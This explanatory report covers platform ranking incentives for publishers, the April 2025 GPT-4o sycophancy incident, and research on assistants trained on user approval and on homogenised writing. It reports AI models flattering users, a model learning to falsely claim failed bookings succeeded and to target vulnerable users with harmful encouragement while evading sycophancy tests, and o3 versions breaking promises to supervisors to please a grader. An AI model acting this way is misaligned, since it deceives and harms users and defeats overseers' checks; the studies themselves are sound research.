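A publisher may dislike what a ranking rewards and still produce it, depending on how much of its audience the platform supplies. Suppose a publisher earns £100,000 a year in proportion to its audience. It could switch from a calm style to an angry one at a fixed cost of £12,000. The platform would then bring it 30% more readers, but it would lose 5% of the readers who come from elsewhere, such as search or email. If the platform supplies a fraction s of its audience, the gain from switching is

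£100,000 × [0.30s − 0.05(1 − s)] − £12,000.

| Platform's share of the publisher's audience | Extra revenue from the platform | Revenue lost elsewhere | Gain or loss after the £12,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £3,000 | £4,500 | −£13,500 |
| 30% | £9,000 | £3,500 | −£6,500 |
| 50% | £15,000 | £2,500 | +£500 |
| 80% | £24,000 | £1,000 | +£11,000 |

The publisher breaks even when the platform supplies about 49% of its audience. A publisher ten times as large with the same switching cost would break even at about 18%. Below about 14%, a publisher of any size that switches loses more readers elsewhere than it gains on the platform.

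In this example, "share" means the proportion of one publisher's audience that comes from the platform, which can differ from the platform's share of the whole population's attention. The two are likely to rise together, because when people do more of their reading through a platform, it usually supplies more of most publishers' readers.

Mediated share may therefore matter more for content shift than for an individual's preferences. A feed can influence one reader whether it has a thousand users or a billion. But a publisher writes the same article for all its readers, so its decision depends on what share of them it reaches through the platform. If the platform's share of the publisher's audience in the example grew from 40% to 60%, the publisher would switch to angry articles even though each reader responded to anger as before, and readers who never use the platform would get those articles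 too.

Small tests of a new ranking miss this effect. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), Hron, Krauth and colleagues add that platforms can't easily put creators into separate treatment groups, and that creators often take time to adapt.

Publishers can also respond by relying less on the platform. In a Digiday poll of European publishers after the 2018 announcement, 30% planned no change to their Facebook strategy and another 30% planned to use other platforms more and Facebook less. Moving elsewhere lowers s and weakens the incentive to adapt. Some publishers, such as LittleThings and Rare, relied on Facebook and had too little audience elsewhere, and these two closed after their audiences collapsed.

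### Specialisation, sameness and clickbait

One publisher chooses between two styles in the worked example. Formal models include many creators, who choose from a continuous range of content and compete for the same users.

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, asked when creators specialise and when they all make the same kind of thing. They represent users and items as vectors. An item's direction is its genre and its length is its quality. Users value an item more when its quality is higher and its genre is closer to their tastes. The platform knows everyone's tastes perfectly and shows each user the item they value most. A creator earns one unit for each user who is shown their item, and the cost of making the item is its quality raised to the power β. With β = 3, doubling quality multiplies the cost by eight.

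Suppose half the users like only drama and half like only comedy, so their arrows are at right angles. An item worth 1 to drama fans has length 1 and costs 1. A comedy-drama worth 1 to both groups has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2). Two separate items would cost 2 in total, so the combined one is cheaper only when β is below 2.

This matches the threshold that Jagadeesan and colleagues proved. For two equal groups whose tastes are at an angle θ, all creators can settle on one genre exactly when

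β ≤ 2 / (1 − cos θ).

The threshold is 2 for two groups at 90 degrees and 4 for two groups at 60 degrees. With β = 3, creators would therefore specialise at 90 degrees but could all make the same genre at 60. The number of creators makes no difference.

The result depends on accurate personalisation. If the platform couldn't distinguish drama fans from comedy fans, it would in effect be serving one average user, and every creator would aim at that average. Better prediction could therefore make creators' work more varied, much as it made viewing at Netflix less concentrated.

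Hron and colleagues studied a platform that sometimes shows users items other than their best match. An item's chance of exposure is proportional to e^(score/τ), where the score measures how well it matches the user and a higher τ means more exploration. If two items score 1 and 0.5, the better match gets 99% of the exposure at τ = 0.1 but only 62% at τ = 1. Creators gain by specialising in particular users when exploration is low, but they move towards content with broad appeal when it is high, because a perfect match then gets little extra exposure. Exploration slowed preference drift in single-user simulations, but in this study it makes creators more alike.

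These two models assume that the platform's score reflects what users value, but the mathematics would be the same if the score measured how likely users were to comment. Creators might then specialise in provoking different groups. Both models also assume that the platform supplies each creator's entire audience, so neither shows what would happen if it supplied a smaller share.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies a flawed objective, engagement, which creators can increase by improving quality or by using tricks such as clickbait. In equilibrium, posts with more of one tend to have more of the other, and the researchers found the same correlation in Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality that users consume. This could happen if creators had been improving quality to make up for annoying tricks and no longer needed to.

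In some cases, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations would. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators respond to what the platform rewards. To fix this, the platform would need a better measure of quality. More accurate predictions of engagement wouldn't help, since the tricks creators use do increase engagement.

Better information can still help in other ways. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform rewards creators with attention. When it lacks full information about viewers and creators, it directs attention more selectively towards valuable viewers and able creators. Creators who stay put in less effort, and whole categories of content may disappear because they no longer get enough attention to be worth making.

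### Newspaper headlines after Facebook demoted politics

A later Facebook change offers more direct evidence of adaptation. On 19 July 2022, the company announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) examines how major American newspapers responded. These newspapers often give an article different headlines in print and online, so the print headline provides a comparison. Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, then compared 3,202 Facebook posts with the matching print headlines over the three weeks before and after the announcement.

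| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between post and print slant, per point of print slant | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Slant of the post itself, per point of print slant | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Average views per post | about 100,000 | about 73,000 |

Emotional tone and the number of posts didn't detectably change. Engagement per view also held steady, which suggests that readers' tastes hadn't suddenly shifted.

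Shen concludes that newspapers moderated their slant once Facebook stopped rewarding it, but the second row of the table suggests a different interpretation. Posts kept more of the print headline's slant, which brought them closer to print but also made posts about the most slanted stories more slanted relative to other posts. Editors seem to have rewritten headlines less for Facebook, which is evidence that they adapted but not that they became more moderate.

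Shen also built a model in which newspapers choose their slant to attract views. In the model, about 90% of the removable extra slant online comes from the algorithm directly favoring certain kinds of slant, beyond what users themselves prefer. Setting the algorithm's weight on engagement to zero would remove only 16%. These estimates assume that newspapers add slant to win exposure, so they are less certain than the measured change in headlines.

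The amount of political content changed much less than its wording did. Zaman and colleagues found that after Facebook began demoting politics in 2021, pages published only about 0.5% fewer political posts than forecast. The difference makes sense if creators make the trade-off described in the worked example. An editor can rewrite a headline for Facebook with almost no effort and without affecting print readers, so even a platform with a small share of a newspaper's audience can influence the wording. Changing which stories a newsroom covers takes far more work and affects all its readers, so a platform would need a much larger share of the audience to make that worthwhile.

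## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: learning from users' approval

After Facebook changed what its feed rewarded, posts changed only as publishers noticed and adapted. An AI assistant writes its own replies, so a change to its training can alter what people read on the day a new version launches. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' approval. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The problem came mainly from the training objective. ChatGPT's reach, about 500 million people a week, affected only how many people could encounter it.

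Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Users are often right, so agreement alone isn't sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April version complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

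### A new reward for approval

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it to imitate good replies written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights make up the objective.

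The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user between chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

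An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless can combine in this way. Someone asks whether to quit their job tomorrow and live off their paintings. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
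|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply wins once approval has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to approval, engineers would see the problem only after combining them, because the frank reply would still win when they tested each change alone. The model is equally capable in every row, and only the objective differs.

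In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the April update to be the first with an additional reward based on them. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Approval also decided the launch

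Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that guided launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users in a randomised trial and tracked thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and how much people used the product. These users seemed to like the model.

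The only warning came from staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

Users' approval therefore counted twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to launch. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same signal. Even without the thumbs reward, a company that keeps whichever version users like best will tend to select flattering versions. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations, where choosing between finished programs brought back an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

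OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch if the model behaved badly, even when user trials looked good.

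ChatGPT had roughly the same audience before, during and after the update, so growth in its reach can't explain the sudden flattery. A leap in model quality probably doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the same model. But the company had changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

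### How the loop differs from a recommender's

| Step | Typical recommender | ChatGPT in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Clicks, viewing and purchases by nearly everyone who uses the service | Ratings from people who choose to give them, along with usage patterns |
| What training maximises | Mostly predicted engagement | A weighted mix of correctness, helpfulness, safety and approval |
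| How often the model changes | Often enough for a one-week campaign on a Chinese video platform to affect later feeds | Five major updates in about a year |
| What a person sees next | Existing items, ranked partly by that person's own history | A newly written reply from a model that all users share, sometimes adjusted by memory |

ChatGPT's feedback loop was slow, with five updates a year, or about one every ten weeks. But each update could change the replies hundreds of millions of people received, within a day or two.

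The most important difference is in the last row. Clicking on football videos mainly changes a person's own feed, whereas giving a thumbs-up to flattery helps train the model that everyone else uses, including people who never rate anything. Training also makes the model write more of the replies that the rewards favour, much as creators on a social platform make more of what the platform rewards.

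OpenAI trained the April version on ratings of earlier replies and withdrew it within days, so ratings of that version's replies probably didn't influence another update. The incident shows what one round of feedback can do, whereas the drift and concentration in simulated recommenders built up over many rounds.

### Many turns with simulated users

A few months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen over repeated turns. They noted that a company can train an assistant on feedback either by repeatedly releasing and retraining it or by using simulated users, the same two ways engineers train recommenders.

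The researchers had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with users simulated by other language models. The model received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained on the results and repeated the process. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

Although the model had already had safety training, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to react badly when the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them their bookings had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage violence or drug use by users who wanted encouragement.

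At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then reran the personal-problem conversations so that only 2% of users could be won over by harmful advice. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Training favours this strategy because it pleases the most users. Out of every 100 users, a model that validates everyone pleases two, one that is frank with everyone pleases 98, and one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. The same kind of ability helped Netflix spread viewing over more titles, but its effect depends on the objective. Here it let the model find the people who would reward bad advice.

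Standard tests for sycophancy mostly missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original model. The researchers tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on users' approval can teach a model but gives little evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour. Training over conversations of up to ten steps didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, though the longer training was unstable. The model could learn to exploit vulnerable users from their immediate reactions, whereas in the simulations of recommenders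 that plan ahead, steering users helped the recommender only over a long horizon.

### Flattery before the thumbs-up

A model could still be sycophantic if users' approval were dropped from its training objective. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its level after later training on preferences between replies. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

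Different kinds of sycophancy may start at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. It found that models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and leaned further if that person was a professor. These models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, but every version with further training gave way to objections more often than the model it came from.

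People also favour flattery less than the usual explanation implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and these gaps often came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

The gap depended heavily on how researchers collected the choices. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the reply they prefer. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A thumbs button in a popular app seems closer to Chatbot Arena's public vote. If so, a company could make its objective less favourable to flattery by changing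 whom it asks and how, while still using people's preferences.

These studies don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because the open models they tested didn't learn from thumbs ratings on a live service. The April reward probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of flattery in a group of models that included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

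Giving a model more information about a user can also increase sycophancy without any retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant's memory works in a similar way. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

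### When stronger optimisation makes it worse

Training harder on a reward increases sycophancy only if the reward favours it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests this with best-of-N, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the one it predicts people would most prefer. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose if the reward model tended to score agreement above correction, and fell if it tended to score correction higher.

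Suppose 30% of a model's replies to some question are flattering. If the reward always ranks flattering replies above frank ones, the highest-ranked of four replies will be flattering unless all four are frank, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If it always ranks frank replies higher, the highest-ranked reply will be flattering only when all four are, so the rate falls to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Real rewards are less consistent, so both changes would be smaller.

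Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran a similar test with a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to confirm dubious beliefs or take over a user's decisions, and used the reward model to select from up to 32 replies to each. The rate of harmful replies hardly changed, so stronger optimisation neither created nor corrected the problem here.

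Longer training may bring a different risk, which is that a model learns to aim at whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, while in the other these preferences were reversed.

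The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. The trend varied by task. In coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, while their response to disagreements between users and developers changed little.

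The grader's judgments in these experiments often differed from users', and the grader wasn't a person giving a thumbs-up. If users' approval were a large part of the reward, a model like the later o3 might pursue approval just as closely, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test this. Further training also improves a model's abilities, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of stronger optimisation from those of better model quality.

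### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues tested whether sycophancy changes what people think, and published an expanded version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They first asked 11 leading models for advice, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

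*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who didn't.

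| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about their own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat probably overstates the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the 2025 version of their paper. They were therefore comparing a flattering assistant with a critical one, and a balanced assistant might have fallen somewhere between. They also measured whether people felt willing to apologise or make changes, not whether they did so.

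In both the live chat and the first imagined-conflict experiment, people rated flattering replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the assistant again. A user can sincerely give a thumbs-up to a reply that has made their judgement worse.

Customers can also push a company to bring back a model's manner after it has tried to change it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that the new model lacked the rapport they had built with the old one, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In October, it announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o if users wanted. Users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth and familiarity more than its flattery, but any training or business decision based on their approval will respond to all three.

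### One conversation in 10,000

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often assistants might mislead people in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In a severe case of distorted belief, for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

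The researchers found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It came mostly from the assistant validating what users already believed, and seldom from invented facts. Users usually asked for the validation, then built on it.

The researchers separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory and ending a relationship over it, or sending a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The table shows how many conversations each rate would produce per day at two levels of use, and includes a round figure of one in 10,000 for comparison. The 100 million figure is Sharma and colleagues' assumption about a large chatbot.

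| | Rate | At 10 million conversations a day | At 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 0.010% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Signs of actions that went against the user's values | 0.018% | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 7,600 | 76,000 |

One conversation in 10,000 sounds negligible, but at 100 million conversations a day it means 10,000 every day.

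Rates this small are hard to measure. If the software wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported. Sharma and colleagues checked the software's ratings against people's and found over 95% were within one level of severity, but the software could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. They warn against treating the figures as precise. The study may also undercount actual harm, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

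About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of all use. The overall rate could therefore rise if users switched from coding to personal advice, even if the model stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much smaller share, often because the users already regretted it. A reward based on these ratings would therefore encourage some harms that users don't notice at the time, while discouraging those they do.

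### Does each person's risk rise with reach?

Multiplying a rate by the number of conversations assumes that the rate stays the same as an assistant gains users. None of these studies varied an assistant's reach, so none tests that assumption. The closest evidence is a trend in the rated Claude conversations, where moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. AI assistants were gaining users during this time. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 800 million later that year.

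But the trend could have many other causes. New Claude models had come out, users may have become more comfortable talking about personal problems, and different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that high-risk topics had become more common, but the rate had also risen within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. They don't attribute it to any one cause.

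Growth could plausibly increase the effect on each person by improving the model. If 2% of users reward harmful validation, 1,000 ratings include about 20 from such users, while 10 million include about 200,000, which gives the model far more examples to learn from. But more data doesn't always help much. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's much larger records would improve Bing's results only slightly.

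Popularity might also increase an assistant's influence through trust. Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, and the label made no significant difference to how much flattery changed people's judgement. But flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. If an assistant seemed more objective because everybody used it, its influence on each person could grow, but testing this would require an experiment on popularity itself.

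Wider use of a flattering assistant can harm relationships disproportionately, even if its effect on each person stays the same. If 10% of people independently ask one about their quarrels, it tells both sides they are right, and encourages neither to apologise, in 1% of quarrels. If 50% ask, this happens in 25% of quarrels. Similarity between simulated Amazon shoppers could also rise faster than adoption.

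## AI assistants and sameness in writing, speech and ideas

An assistant can make its users more alike by offering everyone the same words and ideas, even if it flatters none of them. Experiments and recordings of speech show that people pick up an assistant's wording. Models from rival companies also give similar answers, so the total use of assistants may affect how alike people become more than any one company's share does. There is much less evidence that people's own ideas have converged as a result.

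### How much people ask of assistants

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people in the world, up from 900 million in February. More than 100 million of them were paying. OpenAI gave the new figures at a press briefing that Bloomberg covered, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

ChatGPT also handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). If these were the only two services, ChatGPT would handle about a sixth of all such queries. The executive's figure counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Southern's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026) notes that traffic data don't match this figure, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About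 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI hasn't explained how it compared the two services.

Sameness matters for open-ended requests, which have more than one good answer, but not for questions with one right answer, such as what the capital of France is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) classed three-quarters of about 35,000 real English requests to GPT-4 as open-ended. Of those, 58% asked for creative content and 15% asked for help with brainstorming.

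Personal agents can act on a choice as well as suggest one. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, and that they compete with Meta's Muse. A user whose agent chooses and buys a present has less chance to ignore the choice than someone reading a list of ideas. In the terms of the simulations, agents could raise the adoption rate even if their choices were no better.

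### Better stories that resemble each other

Early experiments found that assistants can help individual writers while making their work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several of them. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less from writer to writer when people worked with a model trained to follow instructions. In a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a model felt more productive, but their ideas converged.

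A writer who gets a good idea from an assistant can't easily tell whether others got the same one. This problem resembles the diversity paradox in simulated shops.

In most of this research, a person wrote and the model made suggestions, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). The paper also cites a comparison of texts written entirely by models with texts written by people. As the collections grew, new content accumulated more slowly in the models' texts than in people's, even when researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety. Sameness could therefore increase as people let models do more of the writing.

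A much larger study found a similar split between individual and collective benefits in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

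Hao and colleagues measured how widely research ranged by mapping each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared batches of papers that used AI with batches of papers that didn't. The typical AI batch covered a 4.63% narrower range, and AI papers were more tightly clustered in over 70% of subfields. The most likely reason is that scientists used AI mostly on topics with plenty of data.

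This is weak evidence about assistants. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as image-recognition networks, and the results for language models are preliminary. A shortage of data in some fields is also a different cause of narrowing from a chatbot giving everyone the same idea. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the tighter clustering of those papers can't have narrowed science as a whole by anywhere near 4.63%.

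*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel in both what it studied and how it combined existing knowledge. The two findings are compatible, since a paper can combine ideas in a new way within a crowded topic.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in scientific writing soon after its release. Writers may have pasted these words from ChatGPT, so researchers also studied speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both. But speakers often prepare talks from notes, which an assistant may have helped to write.

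Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the same words in unscripted conversation. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes that software classified as spontaneous. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose combined use had tracked that word's use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap between the word's use and its control after the release.

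| Type of podcast | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release, compared with control | Use at the end of the study, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in science and technology podcasts is the clearest result, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in these podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than their controls.

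Use of "delve" fell after people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers started to avoid it. If so, users can resist an assistant's influence once they notice it.

People mostly don't notice when they pick up a chatbot's words. In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had spotted the pattern.

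People also pick up words from each other, and the effect in this experiment was about as strong as in studies of human conversation. But ChatGPT talks to far more people than any one person does. A person who says "mug" influences a few friends, while others say "cup" to theirs, so the influences partly cancel. A chatbot that says "mug" to everyone pushes them all toward the same word. Yakura and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated social network, in which a speaker who never changed their word spread it much further from a central position than from a random one, even though each exposure had the same effect.

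However, a rise in the use of one word doesn't show that speech is becoming more uniform. Suppose "delve" appeared in 1% of episodes and rose by 44%, to 1.44%. The chance that exactly one of two random episodes contains it would rise from 2.0% to 2.8%, so speakers would differ slightly more on this word. To show that people now talk more like each other, researchers would have to compare speakers' whole vocabularies.

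### Different companies, similar answers

The podcast study could detect ChatGPT's influence partly because ChatGPT dominated the market for its first 18 months. People can now choose among several assistants, and if the assistants' outputs differed, competition would limit how alike their users could become. *Artificial Hivemind* tested whether different models' outputs differ.

The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of two answers by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company,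 and GPT-4o, made by an American one, scored 0.81. The two models used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, whoever wrote them. They therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

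In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the critics' comparison reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

The critics also don't deny that models give some answers more often than others. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and the original study didn't ask any people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

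Better evidence comes from a study by Wenger and Kenett that included people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found different models' answers on creative tasks to be much more alike than different people's.

Homogenisation depends on the combined share of all assistants that give the same answer, rather than on any one company's share. Suppose half of all writers get their metaphors from an assistant, and every assistant suggests a river 80% of the time. Then 40% of all writers get a river from an assistant, whether one company serves them all or five companies each serve a tenth of writers. If the five assistants had different favourites and suggested them just as often, each favourite would reach only 8% of writers.

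One company's share still determines how many people a change to its model affects. When OpenAI's April 2025 update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, rival assistants didn't change with it. Five companies with similar models have the performative power of one large company only if they all make the same change.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Similar answers are no problem if they are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of test results, one from the AI platform Hugging Face and one from Stanford's HELM project.

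| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
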